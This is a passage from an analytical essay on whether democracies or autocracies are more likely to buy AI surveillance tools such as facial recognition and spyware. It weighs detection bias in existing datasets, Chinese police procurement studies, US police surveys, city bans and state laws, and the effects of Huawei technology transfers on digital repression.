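| Buy from other countries | 30 (60%) | 20 (40%) |
| Buy from both | 10 (20%) | 10 (20%) |
| Buy from at least one | 40 (80%) | 40 (80%) |

A researcher with data only on Chinese sales would report a 20-point lead for autocracies, while one with data only on the other sales would report a 20-point lead for democracies. Adoption is 80% in both groups, so politics here affects only the choice of vendor.

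Greitens, CSIS, and Carter and Carter studied only Chinese suppliers. Leaving out other sellers affects a count of deals more than a list of countries. Feldstein found Chinese technology in 63 of his 75 adopters in 2019, so a list of China's customers would have missed only twelve. But Chinese sellers made only about 15% of the deals in the trade record.

Many governments also buy from both Chinese and American companies. Chinese companies supplied 63 of Feldstein's 75 adopters and American companies supplied 32, so at least 20 countries must have had technology from both. A study of whether countries choose China or the United States needs a separate category for these buyers, and its results may depend on how it defines that category.

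### Whose purchases come to light

Counting tools the same way would not resolve the disagreement if researchers were more likely to learn of some governments' purchases than others'. Democracies have journalists who can ask about a new camera network, courts that can order documents released and, often, public tenders. Privacy International got the Valenciennes contract through a freedom of information request, which almost certainly would not have worked in Turkmenistan.

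Vendors also affect what researchers find. Feldstein thought Huawei had an incentive to advertise its abilities, and was struck by how many of the safe city case studies on its website came from Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. Well-regarded European cities make good references for a company seeking customers. He wrote that other companies deliberately kept documents private. If vendors advertise sales to democracies but not to dictatorships, a list that relies on company publicity will overstate democracies' share of adopters.

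Counts can depend heavily on how thoroughly researchers search. Freedom House's report on internet freedom found Chinese AI surveillance technology in 18 of 65 countries in the year to May 2018. About a year later, Feldstein found it in 47 of the same 65. Some governments may have bought the technology in between, but it seems very unlikely that 29 countries did so that quickly. If all 47 already had it in 2018, the earlier search found only 38% of them.

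The effect on adoption rates is easy to calculate if we ignore false reports:

true rate = recorded rate ÷ share of true adopters that researchers detect

In Feldstein's 2022 data, 50% of autocracies and 58% of democracies have the tools. If researchers detect only 80% of the autocracies that have them, the true rate for autocracies is 50 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5%. Autocracies would then be 4.5 points ahead instead of 8 points behind, assuming researchers detect every democracy that has the tools.

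| Share of true adopters detected | True rate for democracies | True rate for autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 58% | 50% |
| 90% | 65% | 56% |
| 80% | 73% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 83% | 71% |

The 8-point lead of democracies in the 2022 data would reverse if researchers detected adoption in autocracies less than about 86% as often as in democracies. If they found every democracy that has the tools, they would need to miss more than about one in seven of the autocracies that have them. If they found 90% of the democracies, they would need to find fewer than about 77% of the autocracies. A difference of this size seems entirely possible, so the lead is weak evidence that democracies are more likely to adopt the tools.

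False reports instead raise the recorded adoption rate. A signed contract may never produce a working system, as with Safe Philippines, and an announcement can be mistaken for a purchase. If researchers detected 80% of autocracies with the tools but also wrongly listed 5% of those without, a recorded rate of 50% would mean a true rate of 60%, compared with 62.5% if there were no false listings.

Feldstein's 2019 index may be missing some autocracies that use AI surveillance. It left out eight countries for lack of verifiable evidence, and five of them (Angola, Azerbaijan, Belarus, Hungary and Turkmenistan) appear in Feldstein and Kot's inventory as autocracies that bought spyware or phone-extraction tools. The other three, Peru, Sri Lanka and Tunisia, do not appear. Buying spyware doesn't prove that a government has facial recognition, but it makes the circumstantial evidence that it does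 more believable.

Police in democracies can be secretive too. Police in Baltimore hid their aerial surveillance, and police in Mauritius refused to show auditors their lease agreements. Some autocracies, meanwhile, are surprisingly open about police purchases. Beraja and colleagues could study contracts between Chinese police departments and AI companies in detail. Foreign journalists and campaigners also look harder for abuses in China than for purchases in a country such as Portugal.

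### Commercial spyware

Spyware lets an operator break into a phone remotely and read its messages or switch on its microphone. Phone-extraction tools, also known as digital forensics, copy the contents of phones that police have seized. Neither counts as AI surveillance here, because both break into devices instead of automatically identifying or tracking people. They are a useful comparison because Feldstein worked on both lists and used public sources for both.

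Feldstein and Kot found that at least 74 governments, 44 of them autocracies and 30 democracies, bought such tools between 2011 and 2023, and concluded that autocracies were much more likely to buy them. We can calculate each group's rate by dividing its number of buyers by the number of countries V-Dem counted in that group for 2021.

| Regime type | Governments listed | All countries of that type | Share |
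|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | 14 | 34 | 41% |
| Electoral democracy | 16 | 55 | 29% |
| Electoral autocracy | 31 | 60 | 52% |
| Closed autocracy | 13 | 30 | 43% |
| All | 74 | 179 | 41% |

Autocracies lead democracies on spyware by 49% to 34%, a gap of 15 points with a standard error of about 7. Democracies lead by 8 points on AI surveillance, so the gap does seem to differ by tool. A plausible reason is that a city can use cameras for traffic, theft and lost children as well as for watching protesters. Spyware is mainly useful for reading particular people's messages, so governments that fear their opponents have more use for it.

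However, liberal democracies and closed autocracies have almost the same rate. The gap comes from the middle of the scale, where electoral autocracies lead electoral democracies by 23 points. The size of that lead depends partly on the classification used. Six countries listed as electoral autocracies in the spyware data, including India and Singapore, were electoral democracies in Feldstein's 2019 index, while Armenia moved from electoral autocracy to electoral democracy. Putting these seven back in their 2019 categories would cut the lead to about 12 points, though other countries may have changed category too.

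Even if we accept the 15-point gap as reported, it helps little in predicting which countries bought these tools. Guessing that none of the 179 countries had bought them would be right for 105. Guessing that only the electoral autocracies had bought them would be right for 107.

Researchers also find out about spyware differently from cameras. Feldstein and Kot relied on human rights organisations, major newspapers, and groups such as Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto team that examines hacked phones. These sources mostly learn that a government has bought spyware when somebody abuses it. An autocracy that hacks dozens of activists is likely to be found out, while a democracy whose police hack two drug traffickers under a court order may never make the news. Secrecy probably makes the camera lists undercount autocracies, and the reliance on reports of abuse probably makes the spyware list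 undercount democracies. If so, the gap between autocracies and democracies differs less between cameras and spyware than it does in the lists.

According to Sophie in 't Veld, who led the European Parliament's inquiry into Pegasus, 22 customers in at least 14 EU member states acquired the spyware. Feldstein and Kot's country list names its maker, NSO Group, as a supplier to only seven of those states. The other seven or more are democracies, because Hungary, the EU's only electoral autocracy, is among those named. Six other EU countries are on the list for other companies' spyware. Even if all six also bought Pegasus, the list must be missing at least one democracy, and it could be missing seven. Adding seven would raise the rate for democracies from 34% to 42% and cut autocracies' lead from 15 points to 7, about the size of its standard error.

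A leak can reveal which governments bought a tool, whether or not those governments are open about it. In 2015 hackers released 400 gigabytes of data from the Italian spyware company Hacking Team, including invoices and executives' emails. Feldstein and Kot name the company as a supplier to 30 governments, 11 democracies and 19 autocracies. That is 12% of democracies and 21% of autocracies, a gap 1.6 times its standard error. Autocracies therefore still lead, but by less, when the evidence comes largely from a vendor's own files. At the company's peak, its products were in use in 41 countries, so 11 are missing from the list, and the lead would disappear if most of those were democracies.

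Phone-extraction tools are probably the largest omission. Researchers have documented more than 2,000 American law enforcement agencies that bought them, some for use in cases as minor as shoplifting. Yet only a handful of the 74 governments, such as Argentina and Botswana, are on the list for these tools alone. France, Japan, Britain and Sweden are absent, though the Swedish company MSAB sells these tools to governments abroad. It would be surprising if no police force in these four countries had bought one.

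Autocracies are not overrepresented in another count, Top10VPN's *The Global Spyware Market Index*, which covers 73 countries that have bought or used spyware since 2015. Authoritarian or hybrid regimes make up 54% of the suspected customers, according to a summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Top10VPN publishes "Global Spyware Market Index"*. The Economist Intelligence Unit, whose categories the index uses, placed a similar share of countries in those two groups in 2020 (92 of 167, or 55%). Full democracies were underrepresented, at 8% of customers against 14% of countries.

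Differences in supply also make governments hard to compare. Feldstein and Kot found that 56 of the 74 governments bought from companies based in or connected to Israel, where the defence ministry must approve each export. Israel blocked a sale of Pegasus to Ukraine for fear of angering Russia, and it exempts EU members from the human rights assessments it normally requires. Feldstein and Kot left out hacking tools that intelligence agencies develop themselves, so a government with a very capable agency may look less interested in spyware than one that has to buy it. Their list includes Djibouti even though the CIA bought Pegasus for it.

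### What procurement records can add

Public tenders and contracts could fix some of these problems. They give the date, the price, the purchasing agency and often the number of cameras or licences, so researchers can measure how much an agency bought as well as whether it bought anything. Dates show whether a purchase came before or after an attack or a change of government, as Kenya's 2012 tender did. The records also include failed tenders and domestic suppliers, which trade data leave out. They can also show how many agencies did not buy, which no list of adopters does. The 2,000 American agencies with phone-extraction tools are only about one in nine of the country's roughly 18,000 law enforcement agencies.

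But buyers can often avoid open procurement for these tools. Mauritius used a national security exemption and Kenya used direct procurement. A gift like the one to Valenciennes needs no tender. Contracts may also bundle surveillance with other goods, as Kenya's did with police radios, so it is hard to tell from the price what the AI cost. Resellers can hide the vendor. Cellebrite, an Israeli maker of phone-extraction tools, said it had left the Chinese market and began to close its subsidiary there in early 2021. But Feldstein and Kot cite reports that resellers kept supplying Chinese police, and a search for Cellebrite among the sellers would have missed those purchases.

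Adding procurement records can also make a comparison between countries worse, because democracies are more likely to publish them. Suppose 60% of democracies and 60% of autocracies have a tool, and news reports reveal 80% of these purchases in each group, so both recorded rates are 48%. Researchers then search the tender websites of 70% of the democracies and 20% of the autocracies, and find half of the purchases there that the news reports missed. The recorded rates become 52% and 49%. The data are now more complete, but they show a 3-point gap between two groups that have the tool at the same rate.

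Procurement records are best for comparing agencies within a country that publishes nearly all of its contracts. Comparisons between countries also need an estimate of how many purchases the records miss in each group of countries.

### A test that would settle the question

The dataset needed to resolve the disagreement would cover all 179 countries in V-Dem's data and record each tool separately, with the buyer, the vendor, the price, and the dates of the tender, the contract and first use. It would include purchases from domestic vendors and gifts, but leave out sales to private companies. It would pair each purchase with the country's V-Dem scores for the year of the contract, so that a later reclassification of the country would not change how the buyer was classified.

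Two teams should compile the list independently and from different kinds of evidence. One could use news reports, tenders and company publicity. The other could use leaked files, court records, customs data and interviews in the countries themselves, since Feldstein thought that field research would be a useful check on his index. Ecologists use a similar method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many animals they have not seen:

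estimated adopters = adopters found by team A × adopters found by team B ÷ adopters found by both

Suppose team A finds 45 of the 90 autocracies with the tools, team B finds 40, and 36 are on both lists. Team A found 36 of team B's 40, or 90%. If it also found 90% of all the autocracies with the tools, the total is 45 ÷ 0.9 = 50, or 56% of autocracies. If the teams find 52 and 50 of the 89 democracies, with 49 on both lists, the estimate is 53, or 60%. The correction reduces the democracies' lead from 8 points in team A's list to 4. The method assumes that appearing on one list does not make a country more likely to appear on the other. A government that hid its purchases from both teams would still be missing, so the estimates for the most secretive countries would be too low. Most existing lists can't be used this way because they draw on each other, and above all on Feldstein's sources.

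The test itself would be a regression for each tool:

chance of adoption = baseline + effect of autocracy + effects of population, income per person and security threats

The researchers should publish this equation before they see the results, and run it for all sellers together before splitting purchases by seller. With 179 countries, the standard error for autocracy would be at least about 7 percentage points, so the data could reliably detect only a gap of about 15 points or more. If autocracies' adoption rate were higher by that much, it would refute the claim that regime type is a poor predictor of adoption. A smaller gap would leave the direction uncertain but would also limit how useful regime type could be as a predictor. If half of all countries had a tool, knowing regime type would add only about 13 correct guesses out of 179, even with a true gap of 15 points.

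## What cities and provinces under one government show

With 179 countries to compare, researchers can reliably detect only a large gap in adoption between democracies and autocracies. A single country can have many more buyers. China has more than 300 prefectures, the level of government below the province, and the United States has roughly 18,000 law enforcement agencies. Police forces in one country also share a constitution, national laws and mostly the same vendors, so these can't explain why one force buys AI surveillance tools and another does not. Researchers can control for differences in wealth between cities because national statistics record local incomes and budgets.

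Comparing places within one country can show whether local politics matters, for instance whether police buy more AI tools after protests, or whether cities with Republican mayors buy more than cities with Democratic ones. It cannot show whether regime type matters, because the places all have the same national regime. If every police force in China bought facial recognition because the country is an autocracy, a comparison of Chinese prefectures would find no difference in adoption.

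### Unrest and police purchases in China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) provide the best evidence from inside an autocracy. In *AI-tocracy*, they examined whether unrest in a Chinese prefecture leads its police to buy facial recognition. They measured unrest with GDELT, the news database they also used in their trade study, but defined it more narrowly. They counted 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020.

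To measure purchases, the economists collected nearly 3 million government contracts from a finance ministry database covering 2013 to 2019. Of these, 28,023 were between public security bodies and the 7,837 Chinese companies they had identified as makers of facial recognition AI. In one, from 2018, a municipal police department in Heilongjiang ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people. The economists also counted smart city and urban management offices as public security bodies, so some of the contracts may have had more to do with traffic than protest.

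Their main regression is:

police AI contracts next quarter = baseline for the prefecture + baseline for the quarter + effect of unrest this quarter + controls

One standard deviation more unrest was followed by 0.20 standard deviations more police AI contracts, in an analysis that uses fixed effects and controls that include local GDP, population and government revenue. The standard error was 0.04, so the result is very unlikely to be due to chance.

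However, the effect is small for a typical prefecture. The average is 2.4 events of unrest in a quarter, but the standard deviation is about 18 because a few places have a great deal of unrest. Eighteen more events would mean about 0.7 more AI contracts, compared with an average of 1.7. Going from no events to the average number would mean about 0.09 more, a rise of 5%. The same calculation for high-resolution cameras gives a rise of about a third, so police seem to respond to unrest more by buying cameras than by buying AI.

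The timing fits the economists' explanation. Police bought only slightly more AI than usual just before unrest and much more in the following quarter, after which purchases fell back towards their usual level. This is better evidence than the yearly data in the trade study, which could not show whether the unrest or the purchase came first.

### Using the weather to isolate the cause

Something else could still cause both unrest and purchases. A property boom, for example, might provoke protests over land and also leave the police with more money. The economists therefore used the weather to find differences in unrest that were unrelated to such local conditions. A thunderstorm can keep protesters at home, but it gives the police no obvious reason to buy software.

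They took 18 weather measures from 260 stations and used an algorithm to choose the combinations that best predicted unrest in each prefecture on each day. Local weather alone predicted little, because on most days nobody is planning a protest, so they combined it with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. Thunder on a day of unrest elsewhere was among the strongest predictors. They added up the predicted unrest for each quarter and tested whether it led to purchases.

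It did, by 0.38 standard deviations in the simplest version and 0.35 with all the controls. But the algorithm splits the data at random, and the result depends on the split. Across 100 splits, the median was 0.24, so the effect is probably closer to the 0.20 from the ordinary regression than to 0.35 or 0.38.

The method works only if weather affects purchases solely through unrest. Bad weather could also affect purchases by damaging the local economy, but controlling for local income and government revenue hardly changed the estimate. Weather data without information about unrest elsewhere did not predict purchases, which makes a direct effect unlikely.

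### Whether the purchases reduced later protests

Police buy more AI where unrest is common, so a simple comparison would make AI appear to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues instead tested whether weather that usually leads to unrest led to less of it where police already had more AI.

A one-standard-deviation larger stock of police AI reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter. A larger stock of both AI and cameras reduced it by more than half, while cameras alone made no detectable difference. Police departments that bought AI also hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs. Officials who bought the software only for show would have had little reason to change their hiring.

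This evidence is weaker than the evidence on purchases. The estimate for AI alone is only about twice its standard error. For comparison, the economists estimated the effect of AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, and found no clear effect on unrest. But the two estimates differ by only about 1.5 times the standard error of the difference, if we treat them as independent. The number of contracts in this comparison is also unclear, because the paper gives a total of 6,557 in one place and averages that imply about 18,700 in another.

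The results also do not show that AI reduced the total number of protests. In ordinary weather, prefectures with more AI and cameras had somewhat more unrest than otherwise expected, probably because police buy more of these tools where they expect unrest. A reduction appears only when the weather is unusually favourable to protest.

The study shows that unrest helps predict when police in an autocracy will buy AI, even when regime type, vendors and national wealth are the same, but it does not show that autocracy is the reason. Protests can turn into looting, and the economists did not control for crime, so some police may have bought AI to protect shops. Police in a democracy might also respond to unrest by buying AI. The trade study found no such pattern in mature democracies, but it covered imports by whole countries, not purchases by city police.

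### Which American police forces have the tools

American police forces vary widely in size. The Bureau of Justice Statistics, part of the US Department of Justice, regularly collects data from a representative sample of them through its Law Enforcement Management and Administrative Statistics (LEMAS) survey. Brooks (2023) reports the results for sheriffs' offices, which mostly police counties, in *Sheriffs' Offices, Procedures, Policies, and Technology, 2020*.

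| Sworn deputies (full-time equivalent) | Facial recognition | Licence plate readers | Gunshot detection | Predictive policing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 or more | 31% | 90% | 24% | 79% |
| 250–499 | 28% | 78% | 12% | 65% |
| 100–249 | 8% | 61% | 5% | 30% |
| 50–99 | 3% | 35% | 6% | 10% |
| 25–49 | 2% | 25% | 3% | 10% |
| 24 or fewer | 3% | 4% | 3% | 6% |
| All offices | 4% | 20% | 4% | 12% |

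Gunshot detection systems use microphones and software to identify and locate shots. Some of the percentages, including both the 31% and the 24% in the top row, are based on ten or fewer offices. The predictive policing column is hard to interpret because offices were asked whether they used data for that purpose, which might include an analyst using a spreadsheet.

Size still predicts adoption far better here than regime type does between countries. Licence plate readers are used by 90% of the largest offices and 4% of the smallest. This supports the suspicion that Feldstein's ranking by military spending worked mainly because it picked out large countries.

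The adoption rate within a country also depends on whether you count agencies or officers. Only 4% of sheriffs' offices regularly used facial recognition, but those offices employed 22% of deputies.

For *Surveying Surveillance*, Oliver and Kugler (2022) invited the heads of 7,339 town and city police departments to take a survey in mid-2020. Only 6% responded, so the departments that did may be unusual. Plate readers were again more common in larger places. Among departments serving fewer than 2,600 people, 7% had them, compared with 36% of those serving more than 10,000.

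Access to facial recognition followed size much less closely in their survey. It was 7% in the smallest places and 11% in the largest, a gap smaller than its standard error. One reason may be that the top group combines towns of 11,000 people with big cities. Another is that the survey asked about access, and a small department can search a database that another agency runs. The FBI also sometimes searches its own database when local police ask. A town can therefore use facial recognition without buying it, and that use would not appear in procurement records.

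### Cost, grants, race and crime

Oliver and Kugler also asked departments without a tool why they didn't have it, and departments could give more than one reason. Of the 369 that gave reasons for not having facial recognition, 56% said it was too expensive, 50% had never seriously considered it, 20% cited privacy concerns and 16% cited a lack of political support.

These answers suggest that money matters more than politics, but they probably understate the effect of politics. A police chief who knows the city council would reject the technology may never seriously consider it, and would then give lack of consideration as the reason for not using it. Department heads also cannot report all use of facial recognition services, because officers sometimes use them without telling their superiors.

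Federal grants can help cities buy surveillance tools that their own budgets would not cover. According to *Federal Grants Brought the Equipment of the War on Terror Home*, in *Reason* magazine, the Department of Homeland Security began giving cities millions of dollars for counterterrorism equipment in 2003, which helped spread plate readers, drones and facial recognition. A coalition that includes the Action Center on Race and the Economy, a racial justice group, reported that companies had sold local authorities tens of millions of dollars' worth of surveillance equipment paid for with these grants. Aly Panjwani, an analyst at the Action Center, said the grants bypass the usual oversight.

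These grants resemble China's loans to Mauritius in that an outside government lowers the price to the buyer. Neither source estimates how many departments would have bought the equipment anyway. In their survey, Oliver and Kugler found that the smallest departments were the most likely to have body cameras (71%), and they suggest that a federal grant programme from 2015 may be one reason.

Racial composition is hard to separate from size. Oliver and Kugler found that the places with the largest share of white residents had less of every technology they asked about than the places with the smallest share. But 52% of the smallest places were in the whitest group, compared with 22% of the largest, so some of the whitest places may lack tools such as plate readers because they are small.

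The surveys provide even less information about crime, because Brooks groups offices only by size, and Oliver and Kugler group departments by size, urbanisation and ethnicity. Large cities often have more violent crime as well as bigger police budgets, so crime could explain part of the effect of size.

### The party of the mayor

Many American mayoral elections are close, which offers a good way to test whether party matters. A city where a Democrat won with 50.5% of the vote should be much like one where a Republican did, so later differences between them are probably due to the winner's party. *The Partisanship of Mayors Has No Detectable Effect on Police Spending* (de Benedictis-Kessner, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) used this method and two others on nearly three decades of elections in medium and large cities, and found no evidence that the mayor's party changed police spending or the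 number of officers.

If mayors of different parties spend the same on the police, party is unlikely to have a large effect on purchases that depend on the size of the budget. But a purchase as small as Argentina's Clearview AI licence would not show up in a large city's budget, and a mayor could tell the police to spend the same budget differently.

The relevant politics may also be those of the police rather than the mayor. In *Political diversity in US police agencies*, Ba and colleagues (2025) matched the staff lists of 99 of the 100 largest local agencies to voter files and found that police are generally more Republican than the places they serve. A Democratic mayor may therefore approve equipment that a mostly Republican force has chosen.

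Any study of party would also have to control for population size. Large American cities mostly vote for Democrats and small towns mostly for Republicans, so Democratic places would appear more likely to adopt surveillance tools even if party had no effect.

Party also explained little about how welfare agencies used AI. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) compares six cases, looking for a shift from helping claimants to controlling them. The shift occurred in New York and Michigan, where party control had changed over time, but not in Democratic California or Washington. Six cases are too few to rule out an effect of party, and the politics of police software may be different.

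### City bans and their reversal

Politics is much more visible in decisions to restrict the tools. In 2019 San Francisco barred its police and other city agencies from using facial recognition. In September 2020 Portland, Oregon, did the same and also barred businesses from using it in public areas of the city. Both cities are strongly Democratic. California's Democratic legislature banned facial recognition on police body cameras for three years from 2020, then let the ban lapse.

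The New Orleans city council banned police use of facial recognition in December 2020 and allowed it again in July 2022. The Democratic mayor, LaToya Cantrell, celebrated the reversal as a step towards public safety, according to Biometric Update's *US local and state leaders push for police use of facial recognition*. The news outlet Coda Story wrote that the city reportedly had the highest murder rate in the country a few weeks before the vote. A police official admitted at the hearing that he did not know how often officers had used the technology before the ban, or whether it had led to any arrests.

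San Francisco loosened its rules too. London Breed, its Democratic mayor, put Proposition E on the ballot, and voters passed it in March 2024. Biometric Update's *Small and big US communities seek biometrics capabilities for cops* reported that the measure would remove much of the procedure police had to follow before adopting facial recognition and weaken the Police Commission's control over such decisions. In Detroit, another Democratic city, a police commissioner proposed a ban and lost the vote.

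Democrats both imposed and reversed the bans in New Orleans and San Francisco, so a prediction based on the governing party would have missed the reversals. A prediction based on public concern about crime would have done better. This fits the pattern in Latin America, where a government's place on the economic left or right did little to predict whether it would buy these tools, and attitudes to crime seemed a more promising predictor.

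Some conservative places have also considered bans. Biometric Update's *Red or blue, US communities want brakes on government use* reported that the council in West Lafayette, a university town in Indiana, voted 5–4 to advance a ban, which the mayor promised to veto.

### Limits in conservative states

Montana Republicans passed one of the strictest state laws on police use of facial recognition. The Facial Recognition for Government Use Act of 2023 forbids continuous facial surveillance and lets police use facial recognition only to find suspects, victims or witnesses in serious crimes. Officers need a warrant except in an emergency, according to National Law Review's *Montana Passes Law Regulating Facial Recognition Use by Police*. The state must also tell criminal defendants when police have used the technology.

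Utah, where Republicans also control the legislature, limits police use of facial recognition to specified serious offences and emergencies, according to Reason Foundation's *Our privacy laws need upgrades*. ID Tech Wire's *States Advance Facial Recognition Laws Amid Absence of U.S. Federal Regulation* (2025) adds that police there need a warrant for most uses. According to the Better Utah Institute's tracker, a bill sponsored by Ryan Wilcox, a Republican legislator, would go much further by barring police from using any surveillance technology from July 2027 unless a state law specifically authorised it. Courts would have to exclude evidence that police gathered in breach of this rule.

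Conservatives and progressives often give different reasons for these limits. Opponents of facial recognition in New Orleans argued that the software makes more mistakes with some groups and removes people's anonymity in crowds. Daniel Emrich, a Republican state senator in Montana who wrote a separate law on access to electronic communications, cited the principle against unlawful searches (El Semanario, 2026). Libertarian critics of Javier Milei objected to police databases in Argentina on similar grounds.

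### Whether party predicts limits better than purchases

A count of state laws gives a rough test. Tech Policy Press' *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance* lists 15 states that limited police facial recognition in 2024. The limits range from bans that cover only body cameras to much broader rules. The table sorts the states by their vote in the 2020 presidential election.

| 2020 presidential vote | States with a limit | All states | Share |
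|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden (Democrat) | 12 | 25 | 48% |
| Donald Trump (Republican) | 3 | 25 | 12% |

The 36-point gap is three times its standard error and much larger than any gap between democracies and autocracies in Feldstein's index. Yet guessing that the Biden states had a limit and the others did not would be right for 34 states, while guessing that no state had one would be right for 35. The six states that switched to Trump in 2024 all lacked a limit, so sorting by that election instead puts limits in 12 of 19 Democratic states and 3 of 31 Republican ones. Guessing by party would then be right for 40 states.

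Party therefore seems to predict restrictions on surveillance tools better than purchases of them. The table has no controls, though, and Democratic states tend to be richer and more urban. The study of mayors has a much stronger design, but it measures police budgets, not surveillance tools. Party is also a poor predictor of how strict a state's limits are. Tech Policy Press puts Republican Montana and Utah among the seven states with the strongest limits and Democratic Oregon in the weakest group.

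The number of states that regulate facial recognition also depends on the definition. The Security Industry Association's *Guide to State and Local Laws on Facial Recognition Technology* (2025) counts 13 states and 23 local jurisdictions with laws specifically on facial recognition, while ID Tech Wire counts nearly two dozen states with some restriction on it.

A legal limit may have little effect on which tools police can use. Oliver and Kugler note that police can evade a ban by asking a neighbouring force to run a search. None of the departments in their survey said the law prohibited them from using facial recognition, which shows how rare bans were in 2020. If the same is true today, party could strongly predict which places pass limits but only weakly predict which police forces have the tools.

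### Indian states

India's states run their own police forces under different parties, so they allow the same comparison. Press reports cited in *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (2024) describe police AI in three of them. Punjab had facial recognition in 2018 under the centre-left Congress party. Uttar Pradesh launched an AI app for its police the same year under the Hindu nationalist BJP, and Tamil Nadu's system caused a privacy row in 2022 under the DMK, a regional party of the left.

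In these states, as in Bahia and São Paulo in Brazil, governments of different parties buy similar tools. These examples don't show whether one party's states buy them more often.

### Evidence that would settle the point

An American test would need a record of which agencies have each tool, when they got it, and which agencies lack it. The largest public collection is the Atlas of Surveillance, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, compiles from journalists, other campaign groups, government bodies and vendors. EFF acknowledges that agencies sometimes withhold information and journalists sometimes misinterpret it, so an agency missing from the Atlas may still have the tools. Researchers would therefore have to combine the Atlas with surveys like LEMAS, in which agencies can report that they don't have a tool.

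Police radio traffic could reveal some of the tools that agencies don't disclose. Many departments do not disclose that they use ShotSpotter, a commercial gunshot detection system, but their officers mention its alerts over the radio. *Police Behavior Patterns Through Radio Analysis* (2026) describes how researchers can search radio traffic for terms like "ShotSpotter" and track their use over time. The method would work less well for software that officers use at a desk.

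Researchers could then use close elections to test the effect of party on each tool. Sheriffs suit this test because voters elect most of them, often on a party ticket. If about half of the larger sheriffs' offices had a tool, detecting a 10-percentage-point difference between parties would take about 200 narrow Republican wins and 200 narrow Democratic ones. If one election in ten were that close, that would take about 4,000 elections, more than one round of voting in every county would provide.

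Data already exist for comparing cities by crime, size and race. In *Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests*, Johnson, Johnson and colleagues (2022) combined federal police surveys, crime reports and census data for 1,136 cities to study what happened to arrests where police used facial recognition. Researchers could use the same data to identify which cities had the technology, and add the mayor's party and the federal grants each city received.

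To learn whether the Chinese pattern is related to autocracy, researchers would have to repeat the weather study in several democracies that publish police contracts, because China differs from any single country in far more than politics. If city police in those democracies also bought facial recognition after protests that depended on the weather, unrest would be a motive that democracies and autocracies share. If they did not, regime type would be a more plausible explanation for the police purchases in China.

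## Whether democracy changes use more than purchase

A Chinese police force and one in a democracy could buy the same facial recognition software after the same kind of protest and then use it very differently. Most researchers who doubt that regime type predicts adoption, including Feldstein and Gagliardone, believe it does predict abuse. In *The Impact of Chinese Tech Provision on Civil Liberties in Africa* (2020), Gagliardone drew on Feldstein's index and wrote that regime type seems unrelated to which governments adopt these tools or which companies supply them, but that abuses are more likely in authoritarian states.

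This claim is partly true by definition. V-Dem considers freedom of expression and association when it classifies regimes, so a government that arrests people for their posts is more likely to count as an autocracy. A better test is whether governments change their behaviour after they get the technology, and whether autocracies change more than democracies.

### What changed after Huawei's transfers

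Carter and Carter ran this test on the Huawei projects they had used to study who receives the company's technology. For outcomes, they used V-Dem's expert ratings of how often each government blocks political websites, how often it shuts down the internet, how thoroughly it monitors political content on social media, and how likely it is to arrest someone for a critical post. Of these, only social media monitoring is a form of AI surveillance, and none of the ratings covers facial recognition cameras.

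A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading because digital repression was growing worldwide. Recipients also tend to be poorer and more populous than other countries. The researchers therefore used a method called generalized synthetic control, which estimates what would have happened in each recipient country without the transfer. It works as follows:

1. Find the trends that countries without a transfer have in common, such as a worldwide rise in website blocking.
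2. Use the years before each recipient's transfer to estimate how closely that country followed those trends.
3. Extend the trends to the years after the transfer to predict the country's score without it, then subtract this prediction from the actual score.
4. Average the differences across recipients and years.

Suppose the common trend rises by 1 point a year, and a country scores 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 in the five years before its transfer. Its score has risen a tenth as fast as the trend, so its predicted score for the next year is 0.8. If the actual score is 1.2, the estimated effect is 0.4.

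Carter and Carter required at least five years of data before each transfer. They controlled for protests, coups, presidential elections, income and access to electricity, and analysed autocracies and democracies separately. The table shows their estimates for transfers of at least $1 million, which 34 countries received. The last column is the autocracies' estimate minus the democracies', assuming the two are independent.

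| Change in V-Dem score (standard error) | Autocracies | Democracies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website blocking | +0.399 (0.093) | +0.077 (0.052) | 0.322 (0.107) |
| Internet shutdowns | +0.433 (0.102) | −0.125 (0.135) | 0.558 (0.169) |
| Social media monitoring | +0.395 (0.165) | +0.203 (0.135) | 0.192 (0.213) |
| Arrests for online content | +0.207 (0.077) | −0.180 (0.176) | 0.387 (0.192) |

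All four forms of repression increased in autocracies. The average score for website blocking is 0.94 in autocracies, about the level of Uganda in 2021, and −1.28 in democracies, about the level of France or Canada. The 0.399 increase in blocking is 18% of that gap. Carter and Carter put the effects on blocking, shutdowns and monitoring at 20% to 25% of the corresponding gaps between autocracies and democracies, and the effect on arrests at about 10%. The effects grew over time, and ten years after a transfer the increase in shutdowns was about 35% of the gap.

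In democracies, the researchers found "no clear or consistent" effect, which is a weaker claim than no effect. Website blocking rose by 0.14 in democracies that received at least $250,000, an estimate more than twice its standard error. Social media monitoring rose by about 0.2 at every transfer size they tested, roughly half to three-quarters of the increase in autocracies. These monitoring estimates are too imprecise to distinguish the two groups. Regime type therefore seems to matter for shutdowns and website blocking, and probably for arrests, but the data do not show that it matters for social media monitoring, the one outcome that involves AI surveillance.

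### Whether Huawei was the cause

V-Dem's experts might assume that repression increases wherever China is active. Carter and Carter tested for this using Chinese aid, weapons and official finance, and found no similar effect on the ratings. They also found no effect from the general spread of internet, broadband and telephone connections. Freedom House's ratings gave much the same results as V-Dem's. In democracies, its ratings of digital freedom even improved after Huawei transfers, because internet access and the availability of content improved.

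The timing of the purchases is a harder problem. A government that has decided to tighten control might order a new network and start blocking websites in the same year, and it might have blocked them anyway. The researchers tested their method by hiding some of the years before each transfer and predicting them, and the predictions matched the actual scores. This makes it unlikely that repression was already rising faster in the recipient countries, but it doesn't rule out a policy change that led to both the purchase and the repression.

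Most of the money also went to telecommunications. A government that controls a modern network can shut it down or filter it more easily, but that is weak evidence about what police do with cameras. Carter and Carter expect safe city projects to aid repression more than university training courses do, but their data do not separate the two. Huawei's contracts often contain confidentiality clauses, so the comparison group probably includes some recipients by mistake, which would make the estimated effects too small.

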